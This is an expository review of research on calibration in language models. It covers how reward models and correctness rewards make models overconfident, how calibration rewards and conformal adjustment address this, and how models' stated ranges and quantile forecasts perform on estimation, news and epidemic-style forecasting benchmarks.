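In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models prefer confident answers. They took pairs of responses, one better than the other, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response. The number was random, between 7 and 10 for high confidence and between 0 and 3 for low. They then had reward models score two copies of the same response that differed only in that line.

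The reward models consistently scored the confident copy of a response higher, whether the response was the better or worse of its pair. They were good at telling the two responses in a pair apart when neither included a confidence. When the researchers put high confidence on the worse response and low confidence on the better one, the reward models chose the worse response much more often.

The same team asked two models commonsense questions before and after preference training, and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings covered a fairly broad range before the training and were mostly at the top of the scale after it. This evidence is circumstantial, because the team didn't trace these models' training back to the reward models it had tested. But it fits the prediction that a bonus for confident wording would move a model from "60%" toward "95%".

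Leng and colleagues point out that the data used to train reward models rarely contains stated confidences. The reward models may have learned to associate confident wording with good answers in general, then applied that association to numerical confidences.

Benchmarks also encourage confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense repeat an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most tests score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 more on average than admitting ignorance. Developers who select models by test scores will tend to select those that always guess.

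Leng and colleagues tried two fixes. The first trains the reward model further so that it scores good responses higher when they state high confidence and bad responses higher when they state low confidence. On grade-school math problems, it cut the calibration error of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by 6.4 points compared with ordinary RLHF, and accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

The second repair leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the response, gets a score r for what remains, and compares r with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The final reward is

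r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the response scores one point above average, stating 90% adds 0.8 and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a response one point below average, the signs are reversed.

This repair also reduced overconfidence, but the formula isn't a proper scoring rule because the bonus is linear in s. If a model's estimate of its answer's quality is even slightly above average, stating 100% maximizes its expected bonus, and if the estimate is slightly below average, stating 0% does. A model trained to the optimum would therefore state only 0% or 100%.

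### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

A program that checks answers against a key can't be swayed by confident wording. But as explained earlier, a reward for correctness still favours putting all the probability on one answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on confidence by training Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers only, then testing it on problems from a 2024 US competition.

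The model became more accurate, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of the calibration error that counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The standard deviation of the confidences fell from about 0.08 to 0.03, and nearly all of them were close to 100%, which left less room to distinguish good answers from bad ones by their confidence.

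The gap was large in a much stronger model tested on unsolved mathematics problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 for 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 of the problems, mostly because somebody had already solved them or the statement was faulty.

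On the remaining 87, the model's average stated chance was 61.7%, so it should have solved about 54. It solved nine.

| Stated chance | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

The model solved nine open research problems, but its probability estimates were very poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Stating 10% every time would have scored about 0.09. According to the researchers, the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as though it were most of a proof.

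The model's ranking of the problems was more useful than the probabilities it stated. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use such estimates to decide which problems to try first, though four successes are too few to measure the advantage well.

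The request may have inflated the numbers, because it called for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance. A model that could find only 20 would have had to overstate the chances of others or return a short list. The study also tested a single model, with no earlier version for comparison, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the overconfidence.

Predicting whether an answer will be correct before trying the question is a different task from judging an answer already given, and training on one kind of question may not carry over to another. Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, sampling 30 answers to each training question to measure how often it was right. After training on trivia, the model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On other tasks they were often poorly calibrated, and the model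 mostly underestimated its chance of being correct.

### Adding confidence to the reward

If a reward for correctness alone produces overconfidence, a natural remedy is to reward accurate confidence as well. Damani and colleagues did this in 2025 with reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

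R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% earns 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer at 90% earns −0.81.

Suppose the chosen answer has a chance p of being right. The average of c is p, and the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

The first term is largest for the answer most likely to be right, and the second is zero when the model states that answer's true chance of being right. The model should therefore still answer with the mode, but state its true probability. If the most likely diagnosis has a 40% chance of being right, giving it with 40% confidence scores 0.16 on average, and giving it with 95% confidence scores −0.14. Giving a diagnosis that has a 30% chance, with 30% confidence, scores 0.09.

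Some other proper scoring rules could favor wrong answers here. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest 40% answer would score 0.4 − 0.67 = −0.27 on average. An obviously wrong answer given with 0% confidence would score higher, at zero. The Brier version avoids this because its average score for an honest answer, p², is never negative.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested RLCR on Qwen3-8B with DDXPlus, a large set of medical cases. Each case describes a patient's symptoms and history, and its answer key lists every diagnosis plausible given that information. The model trained with RLCR had a calibration error of 0.02 and an accuracy of 55%, compared with 0.34 and 50% for a model trained only to be correct.

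When Ma and colleagues used RLCR on competition mathematics, it reduced overconfidence, but the model solved noticeably fewer problems than after ordinary training. They blame a conflict between improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence. If a model's more confident answers are more often right, changes that raise accuracy tend to raise confidence too, but an overconfident model needs to become less confident.

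In the formula above, the best answer and an honest confidence go together at the optimum, so the two goals don't conflict there. They can conflict during training, because both parts of the reward adjust the same weights. Ma and colleagues therefore apply the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the calibration reward only to the text that states the confidence. To make the calibration reward less noisy, they compare the confidence with both the result of the single attempt and the share of right answers among several attempts at the same problem.

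On five sets of mathematics problems, this method matched the accuracy of ordinary training and beat RLCR by 4.3%. It reduced the model's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128.

### Rewarding a list of answers

RLCR still returns one answer. A doctor who learns that tuberculosis has a 40% chance would also want to know what the other 60% might be. Puri and colleagues extended the reward to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence:

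R = (c₁ + … + c_K) − [(q₁ − c₁)² + … + (q_K − c_K)²] / K

The first part of the reward counts the correct answers, and the second is the average Brier score over the list. The reward is highest when the model lists the K answers most likely to be correct and states each one's true chance of being correct. If two answers are the same, the reward is zero. For questions with only one right answer, the model also loses a separate formatting reward if its confidences add up to more than 100%.

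In one of the paper's examples, the patient is underweight, has a fever and is coughing up blood. The model ranks three diseases in its reasoning and gives tuberculosis 40%, pneumonia 30% and bronchitis 30%. Bronchitis gets the same 30% as pneumonia even though the model ranked it as less likely than the other two, perhaps to make the numbers add up to 100%. The reward depends on which diagnoses the answer key accepts.

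| Diagnoses accepted | Number correct | Average Brier score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis only | 1 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Pneumonia only | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All three | 3 | 0.45 | 2.55 |
| None of them | 0 | 0.11 | −0.11 |

If all three are acceptable, the model would have earned the full 3 points by giving each 100%. Each percentage in this dataset is therefore the chance that a diagnosis is on the accepted list, not a share of a single distribution, and the percentages can add up to far more than 100%. For another patient in the paper with many of the same symptoms, the list has nine entries, including these three diseases. The model's answers for that patient were pulmonary embolism at 45%, which is not on the list, and pneumonia at 35% and tuberculosis at 20%, which are.

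The next table shows the results on DDXPlus. For the models that give one answer, the researchers sampled three separate answers to make a set. They also asked those models, without further training, for a list of three answers.

| Training and request | Correct answers per set | First answer right | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward, one answer | 0.62 | 50% | 0.34 | 0.35 |
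| Same model, asked for three | 0.67 | 42% | not reported | not reported |
| Correctness reward, list of three | 0.79 | 42% | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| RLCR, one answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| Same model, asked for three | 0.49 | 32% | not reported | not reported |
| RLCR, list of three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 | 0.24 |

The calibration error and Brier score cover only the first answer, or one of the three samples for the one-answer models. The paper's formula for correct answers divides by three, but its results on a programming task exceed 1, so the table must report a count. The count seems to include repeated diagnoses only once, since otherwise three answers that are each right half the time would give 1.5.

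Training on lists raised the number of correct diagnoses per patient from 0.62 to 0.79, but the first answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 42%. The drop seems to come from asking for three diagnoses rather than from the training, because the one-answer model's accuracy also fell to 42% when the researchers asked it for three. Training on lists then added correct alternatives without lowering accuracy further. With RLCR, just asking for three diagnoses cut the first answer's accuracy from 55% to 32%, and training on lists raised it to 43%.

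The reward may explain why the first answer doesn't recover fully. It doesn't depend on the order of the list, so it doesn't encourage the model to put the best diagnosis first. An obvious thing to try would be a small bonus for a correct first answer.

For now, the better method depends on how the diagnosis will be used. For someone who will act on a single diagnosis, the model that gives one is better, because it was right for 8 more patients in every 100 (12 more with RLCR). A doctor who is choosing which tests to order can check several possibilities, and would get 17 more acceptable diagnoses per 100 patients from the list. With the correctness reward, the list also used fewer tokens, averaging 677 compared with 1,191 for three separate answers.

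Accuracy doesn't always fall, either. Puri and colleagues also used trivia questions with one right answer, and removed some of the paragraphs needed to find it. With the correctness reward, training on lists raised the average number of correct answers per set from 0.17 to 0.27, and the first answer was right 19% of the time with either method. On the programming task, the first answer's accuracy rose from 29% to 49%.

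### Calibrated but not very informative

The calibration errors of 0.01 and 0.02 on the medical cases are very low, but the Brier scores are only slightly better than a constant confidence would achieve. The RLCR list's first answer is right 43% of the time, so stating 43% for every patient would score 0.43 × 0.57, or about 0.245. The trained model scored 0.24. For the one-answer version of RLCR, a constant confidence would score about 0.248, and the model scored 0.24. Both models learned how often they are right on average, but their confidences did little to separate the patients they diagnosed correctly from the rest. This may be partly unavoidable if the symptoms don't contain enough information.

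On the trivia questions, confidence was less accurate after list training than after one-answer RLCR, with a calibration error of 0.31 for the first answer, compared with 0.13. Puri and colleagues found that the model strongly tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. Calibrated confidences would have added up to less than 30% on average, leaving the rest for answers not on the list. The reward favours such lists, but training could reinforce them only when the model produced them, which it rarely did.

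## Ranges for unknown quantities

When the answer is a number, researchers usually ask for a range. A model that reported only its mode would write the same number at both ends. Models write wider ranges than that, but in most tests the ranges are too narrow.

### FermiEval

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, FermiEval, from the order-of-magnitude questions in Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Every answer is a power of ten. For example, the answer key gives 10¹³ for the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. They prompt the model to reason briefly and then give two whole numbers, L and U, such that the answer lies between 10^L and 10^U with the requested probability. L and U can be equal if the model assigns enough probability to one power of ten.

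The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, all cheap models from 2024 and 2025. The models' 99% ranges contained the answer about 65% of the time on average. Coverage hardly changed as the requested level rose from 90% to 99.8%, even though the permitted chance of error fell from one in ten to one in five hundred. Three open models had the same problem.

The table compares GPT-4o-mini's stated ranges with two alternatives on 500 test questions. The interval score (lower is better) is the width of a range plus a penalty if the range misses the true value. The penalty is 20 times the size of the miss for a 90% range and 200 times for a 99% range, so scores are comparable only within a row.

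| Requested | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, stated range after conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

### A spread that the model doesn't state

Epstein and colleagues built ranges from token probabilities by having the model answer with a single power of ten and looking up the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. They then added powers to the range, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passed the requested level. Suppose the model gives 10⁵ a probability of 40%, 10⁶ 30%, 10⁴ 15%, 10⁷ 10% and 10⁸ 5%. The first three add up to 85%, so a 90% range also includes 10⁷ and runs from 10⁴ to 10⁷.

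These ranges came much closer to the requested coverage, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini assigns non-negligible probability to answers outside its stated range. For coins and surveys, by contrast, token probabilities were far more concentrated than the stated distributions.

Some independent evidence shows that models carry this kind of information. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B series of numbers to continue and drew 100 continuations of each. They then trained a small network to predict the spread of those draws from the model's internal state before it had written anything. The predictions closely matched the actual spread. But this spread measures how much the model's answers vary, and a model can give nearly the same wrong answer every time.

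The GPT-4o-mini result can't establish that models in general have more information about their uncertainty than their stated ranges convey. Epstein and colleagues could run the comparison on only one of their three main models, because the other two companies didn't return enough token probabilities. The model could also reason before stating a range, whereas the token probabilities came from an immediate answer. Reasoning often narrows the probabilities that follow it, which may explain some of the difference in width. At the 90% level, the ranges from token probabilities had a worse interval score than the stated ones, because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the reduction in the penalty for missing the true value.

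A much larger experiment on the same 500 questions suggests that sampling won't always reveal enough spread. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on each question many times. For the typical model, about 89% of its error variance came from error shared by all its answers to a question, and only 11% from differences between those answers. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range built from the spread of repeated answers would contain the truth only about 44% of the time. These models reasoned first, and the researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.4, which also narrows the spread. Even so, 44% is far below GPT-4o-mini's 85%.

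### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a hypothesis they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that the model has a full distribution for the answer, but that each reply is based on only a slice of it. The slice always contains the same share of the probability, β, but its position is random. The model correctly calculates a range from the slice as if it were the whole distribution.

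If the full distribution is accurate, the coverage of a range is β times the requested level, so it can never exceed β. With β = 0.65, requests for 90%, 95%, 99% and 99.8% would produce coverage of 58.5%, 61.8%, 64.4% and 64.9%, which is close to what GPT-4o-mini achieved.

The hypothesis also predicts that pooling many ranges will fix the problem. Take the 90% ranges again. Because the slice moves, the lower end can fall anywhere from the 3.25th to the 38.25th percentile of the full distribution, with every position equally likely. One lower end in twenty will fall below

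3.25 + 0.05 × (38.25 − 3.25) = 5

which is exactly where a correct 90% range should begin. By the same reasoning, the 95th percentile of the upper ends falls at the 95th percentile of the full distribution. A user could therefore ask for the range a few hundred times, take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends, and get a correct range without knowing β. Taking the median of each end would not work, because the result would still contain only 58.5% of the probability.

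Epstein and colleagues proved this but ran no experiment that pooled stated ranges to test it. They dropped a related method that samples many answers because it cost too much.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging 30 best guesses from the same model reduced its error on these questions by only 1.0% for the typical model. The hypothesis predicts a similarly small reduction. With β = 0.65, the middle of the slice always lies between the 32.5th and 67.5th percentiles of the full distribution. For a bell curve, repeated best guesses would then share about 94% of their error variance, close to the 89% observed. Averaging them therefore can't help much, even if pooling the ends of the ranges would.

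A direct test would be to repeat a question and see how much the ends of the model's ranges move. If the perception tunnel explains the flat coverage, they should move a great deal. Another possible explanation is that the model habitually writes its best guess plus or minus an order of magnitude, whatever level the user requests. In that case the ends would hardly move, and pooling would achieve nothing. Pooling would also fail if the full distribution were in the wrong place. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, and more answers from the same model won't remove that error.

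### Conformal adjustment

A user who has the answers to some earlier questions can correct the ranges without knowing why they are too narrow. Conformal adjustment widens the model's next range by an amount based on its past misses.

For each earlier question, one measures how far the truth lay beyond the nearer end of the range, counting it as negative if the truth lay inside. Suppose a model has given 80% ranges for nine questions, and these distances, in powers of ten and sorted from smallest to largest, are

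−2, −1, −1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4

Only five of the nine ranges contained the true value. If the next question's distance is sorted with the nine distances so far, from smallest to largest, it is equally likely to take any of the ten places. It therefore has an 80% chance of being no larger than the eighth smallest of those nine, which is 2. Moving both ends of a range outward by two powers of ten gives the requested coverage, so a new range of 10⁵ to 10⁷ becomes 10³ to 10⁹.

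With 500 earlier questions as data, this method brought all three main models in FermiEval close to the requested coverage. It also improved the interval score at every level, lowering the average at 99% from 293 to 119. GPT-4o-mini did better with this method than with token probabilities at all three levels in the table.

The guarantee holds only if the new question resembles the old ones, which is a serious limitation for forecasts of unusual events. It also holds only on average over many questions. This version widens every range by the same amount, even those already wide enough, so it doesn't help identify which of a model's estimates are less reliable.

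### Which uncertainty did the prompt ask for?

The worst coverage comes from questions about population statistics. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for figures such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, each with a 95% range. The 400 questions drew on personality tests, health surveys and job listings. Coverage was between 9% and 44%, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 42.6% and GPT-5.2 at 20%. More reasoning effort made the ranges somewhat wider but did not significantly improve coverage.

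Hobor and colleagues' conformal adjustment multiplies the width of each range instead of adding a fixed amount, so wider ranges grow more. The new range extends on each side of the estimate by typically 2 to 5 times the old range's full width. They describe this as widening the ranges 2 to 5 times, but because the extension applies to both sides, their formula makes the ranges 4 to 10 times as wide.

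The wording of the questions may explain part of this result. The paper's example question asks for "a 95% confidence interval", which for a survey percentage normally means the margin of error from interviewing a limited number of people. A model that interpreted the request this way would give a range of a few percentage points, even if it was very unsure of the percentage itself.

In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) avoided this ambiguity by telling models to express their uncertainty about the true population figure. They asked six older models, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, for full probability distributions for 178 statistics. Hobor and colleagues also used two of the three data sources, a national health survey and a set of job listings. On these, the true figure was within two standard deviations of the best models' estimates more than 80% of the time. It would be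 95% for a calibrated bell curve, so the models were still somewhat overconfident, but much less so than in the other study.

The questions were not identical, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wording was responsible. Renda and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4o and o4-mini for the parameters of a distribution instead of five percentiles made little difference. Changing the temperature or reasoning effort didn't matter much either. Specifying in the prompt which kind of uncertainty is meant may help more than refining the format. The models were overconfident about start-up funding and health but tended to hedge on the job-market figures.

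### QuantSightBench

FermiEval and the population questions are about facts that somebody could already know. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead tested ranges for quantities in the news. A program generated 1,000 questions from articles, with answers due between September 2025 and January 2026. About a quarter are about business, finance and technology, and the rest cover topics such as politics, transport and sport. One question is about the world's silver shortfall in 2025, which turned out to be 117.6 million ounces.

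Eleven models received the questions in three ways: alone, with a short background note, or with a tool for searching about 320,000 news articles. According to their developers, all 11 models had knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. For eight of the models, the table shows how many of the 90% ranges contained the true value when the models could search.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
|---|---|
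| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 61.5% |

None of the 11 models reached 90%. These figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because they could recall or look up the answers to some questions instead. Of the paper's three example questions, one asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which they settled in November 2024. Another asks for the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash that happened in June 2025.

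Newer models generally did better than their predecessors from the same company. More reasoning effort helped some models more than others. With the background note and no search, Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65% at low effort to 73% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's stayed between 76% and 78%.

Background information usually improved both coverage and the interval score, and search usually improved them further. The open models gained most. The strongest models gained less, and GPT-5.1's coverage was slightly lower with search than with the background note alone. Coverage was about 86% when models searched once and 65% when they searched five times. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this drop to models searching longer on harder questions, which seems more likely than searching itself reducing coverage.

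Qin and Andriushchenko asked three models for 80%, 90% and 95% ranges. Unlike the models in FermiEval, these gave wider ranges at higher levels, but the ranges did not widen enough, and the shortfall was largest at 95%. When the prompt asked for a range without specifying a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 74% to 67%. Someone who asks only for "a range" will probably get one that is even more overconfident.

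Coverage was also lower for larger values. Most models' ranges contained more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10 but fewer than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' ranges contained less than half of these larger values.

### Do ranges widen when estimates are worse?

A model that can identify hard questions should give wider ranges for them. Qin and Andriushchenko report that all the models did this, but their measure would show some of this pattern even if a model never changed its range. They divide both the width of the range and the error of its midpoint by the true value. Suppose a model answers "80 to 120" to two questions. If the truth is 100, the relative width is 0.4 and the error is zero. If the truth is 50, the relative width is 0.8 and the error is 1. The relative width increases with the error even though the model gave the same range both times.

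*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. Vivalt gave models the plans that economists had registered before running their experiments and asked them to forecast the results, with a 10th and a 90th percentile for each. The papers came out in 2026, after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Errors and range widths are in standard deviations of the outcome, a scale that doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors.

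For five of the six models, the ranges were also about the right width. They should have contained 80% of the results, and they contained between 74.7% and 82.9% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.1's ranges contained only 65.3%. The 1,459 questions come from just 36 papers, and GPT-6 Astra was eligible for only 21 of them, so there were fewer independent tests than questions. Vivalt could not rule out 80% coverage for any of the five models, but the data would probably not have revealed a shortfall of a few points.

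The task must account for a good part of the difference between the results of Vivalt's test and QuantSightBench. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% ranges were close to calibrated in Vivalt's test, but its 90% ranges covered only 73.6% of the true values in QuantSightBench. Improvement in models during 2026 could explain why GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow in both tests, but not why the same Claude model did well in only one. Most effects in economics experiments are small, so their usual size is a reasonable guide to how wide a range should be. News questions have no such common scale, since one may concern a percentage and the next a number of people in the millions. Vivalt also instructed the models to allow for both their uncertainty about the effect and the chance variation in the experiment.

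## Growth that may stop: forecasts of epidemics, house prices and inflation

Setting a range is harder when a quantity grows by a percentage every day. If case counts double every ten days, they will be eight times as high in a month and about two million times as high in 210 days, unless something stops the growth. A forecaster has to judge how likely the growth is to stop as well as how fast the numbers are rising.

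Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, gave language models the early part of series like this and asked for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of a later value. They tested about 30 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by average CRPS. They compared this ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one measure of general ability. In the correlations below, +1 means that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

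### Strategy games

The first test used Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave the model a written report on the game so far, and asked it to forecast quantities such as a civilisation's treasury or number of cities. For forecasts 30 turns ahead, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.67. For forecasts 210 turns ahead, it was −0.42, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

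Misreading the reports doesn't explain this. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) includes questions about turn 60 itself, and nine models answered them almost perfectly.

The reversal appeared only for quantities that often fall. In 91% of games, the treasury ended more than 40% below its peak. At the longest horizon, the correlation was −0.46 for the treasury, −0.36 for territory, −0.12 for population and −0.10 for the number of cities. It was +0.22 for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and +0.12 for the overall score. Only the treasury result was statistically significant, so the pattern across all six matters more than any single correlation.

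### Accelerating growth and straight lines

A game has too many moving parts to show what causes the reversal, so Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model. Each day,

new infections = β × S × I / N

where S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number infected, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. At first almost everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially. Some time between day 70 and day 149, an intervention cuts β by 30% to 70%, and cases peak and decline. The language models saw 60 days of bare numbers, with no hint that they described an epidemic, and forecast up to 210 days ahead. The correlation was −0.62.

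The researchers then repeated the test with series that grew in a straight line before a sudden drop. The correlation was +0.61 when the series resumed its old trend after the drop, and +0.70 when the drop was permanent. A sudden drop alone therefore doesn't put capable models at a disadvantage.

This control is limited because extending an exponential curve too far can produce a much larger error than extending a straight line too far. Capable models might follow both kinds of trend equally closely but make large errors only on the exponential ones. The researchers also didn't test accelerating growth that continues, where following the trend would have been right.

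### Model size and post-training

Some earlier evidence suggested that post-training harms forecasts of number series. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) wrote series out as digits, had models continue each one about 20 times, and used the spread of the continuations as the forecast. Base models that did better on a general knowledge test also forecast better. But the chat versions of LLaMA-2 typically had a worse CRPS than the base versions, and GPT-4 had a worse CRPS than GPT-3. The GPT-4 result is hard to interpret because GPT-4 also splits numbers into tokens differently.

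Merrill and colleagues used the same method on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 with 70 and 405 billion parameters. All four models continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series without crashes, ten times each. The table gives the CRPS 210 days ahead (lower is better). The trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme series at both ends.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
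|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruction-tuned | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruction-tuned | 23,000 | 36 quadrillion | 5.8 |

No simulated population had more than a million people, though nothing in the models' input showed this. With errors this extreme, the median is more reliable than the mean. By the median, post-training made the smaller model's forecasts little worse but the larger model's about 34 times worse. It made the CRPS at least ten times worse on 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. The larger base model was also worse than the smaller one, so both size and post-training contributed. At 16 days, however, the four medians were close together.

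These are sampled distributions, so they can't show that post-training has the same effect on stated quantiles. The instruction-tuned models also had to continue a bare list of numbers, which is not how people normally prompt them. Since Meta's post-training includes several stages, the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

### Real epidemics, prices and inflation

The researchers next used historical data, again as numbers without labels.

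| Series | Horizon | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
| US measles, 1,339 seasons in individual states, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| The same measles seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| Recent US influenza, 50 regional seasons | pooled | +0.14 |
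| Severe US influenza epidemics, 1919–1951 | pooled | +0.22 |

Neither influenza result is distinguishable from zero, and the historical test covered only seven models. Merrill and colleagues had predicted that the reversal would require accelerating growth, and they attribute the null result for influenza to its milder peaks. The typical overshoot was only about threefold even in the most explosive historical epidemics. This supports their explanation, although a null result from so few models is weak evidence.

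### What happens to the quantiles

More capable models gave wider distributions than weaker models. The correlation between capability and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile was +0.73 in the games and +0.45 for measles. If capable models had simply reported the most likely value, their distributions would have been narrow.

The researchers scored each quantile separately with the pinball loss to find out which part of the distribution was wrong. For a 90th percentile, the penalty is 0.9 for every unit by which the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 for every unit by which it is below. For the four game quantities that can fall, the correlation between capability and the accuracy of the 90th percentile went from +0.78 at the shortest horizon to −0.57 at the longest. The correlation for the 10th percentile barely changed. As capability increases, the upper quantiles rise with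 the trend, but the lowest stays roughly the same.

A high upper quantile can be reasonable. Suppose weekly cases have a 70% chance of levelling off at 600 and a 30% chance of reaching 10,000. The correct median is 600 and the correct 90th percentile is 10,000. A model that extrapolates the growth trend puts its median near 10,000 as well. Its reported distribution is still wide, but most of the probability is on continued growth.

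Claude Opus 4.6 did this with Brazilian prices from 1985 to 1989. It wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform), adding downside uncertainty", but gave that possibility far too little weight. It continued, "But following the trend", and produced medians roughly seven million times too high.

Outcomes exceeded the upper quantiles more often than they should have. About 90% of outcomes should fall below a 90th percentile, but on average only 61% did in the games at the longest horizon, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. More capable models came closer to 90%, so their upper quantiles were better calibrated even though their average score was worse.

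Under the pinball loss, one very large overshoot can outweigh many smaller undershoots. If 79 measles outcomes are each 1,000 cases above the forecast's 90th percentile, the total loss is 79 × 900 = 71,100. A single 90th percentile that is a million cases too high adds a loss of 100,000. On the measles data, three versions of Mistral Large had an average CRPS of about 400, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Grok 4.1 model each averaged more than 100,000. Averages that large probably come from a limited number of extreme overshoots.

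Merrill and colleagues instead attribute the measles losses to the many routine seasons in which the outcome stayed low. This explanation doesn't fit well with their own figures, since only 10% of measles outcomes were below the stated median.

The lower quantiles could also be too high, even in a very wide distribution. In describing the game benchmark, Lee, Merrill and Karger cite an analysis in which about half of treasury outcomes fell below the stated 10th percentile at the two longest horizons.

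### One forecast, two scores

The same forecast can do well on a yes/no question and badly on CRPS. Suppose a hospital asks how many cases there will be in a given week and whether there will be more than 500. A cautious forecaster gives 400 and 700 cases a 50% chance each. A trend-follower gives 400 cases a 20% chance, 700 a 40% chance and 10,000 a 40% chance. There turn out to be 600 cases.

On the yes/no question, the cautious forecaster gave a 50% chance of more than 500 cases and got a Brier score of 0.25. The trend-follower gave 80% and got 0.04, which is much better. For the CRPS, we multiply each squared error by the width of the range of thresholds it covers.

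| Thresholds | Cautious | Trend-following |
|---|---|---|
| 400 to 600 | 0.5² × 200 = 50 | 0.2² × 200 = 8 |
| 600 to 700 | 0.5² × 100 = 25 | 0.8² × 100 = 64 |
| 700 to 10,000 | 0 | 0.4² × 9,300 = 1,488 |
| **CRPS** | **75** | **1,560** |

The trend-follower scores about 21 times worse, almost entirely because of thresholds far above the outcome. A hospital would still prefer its forecast for deciding whether to open another ward, but not for ordering supplies for the expected number of patients.

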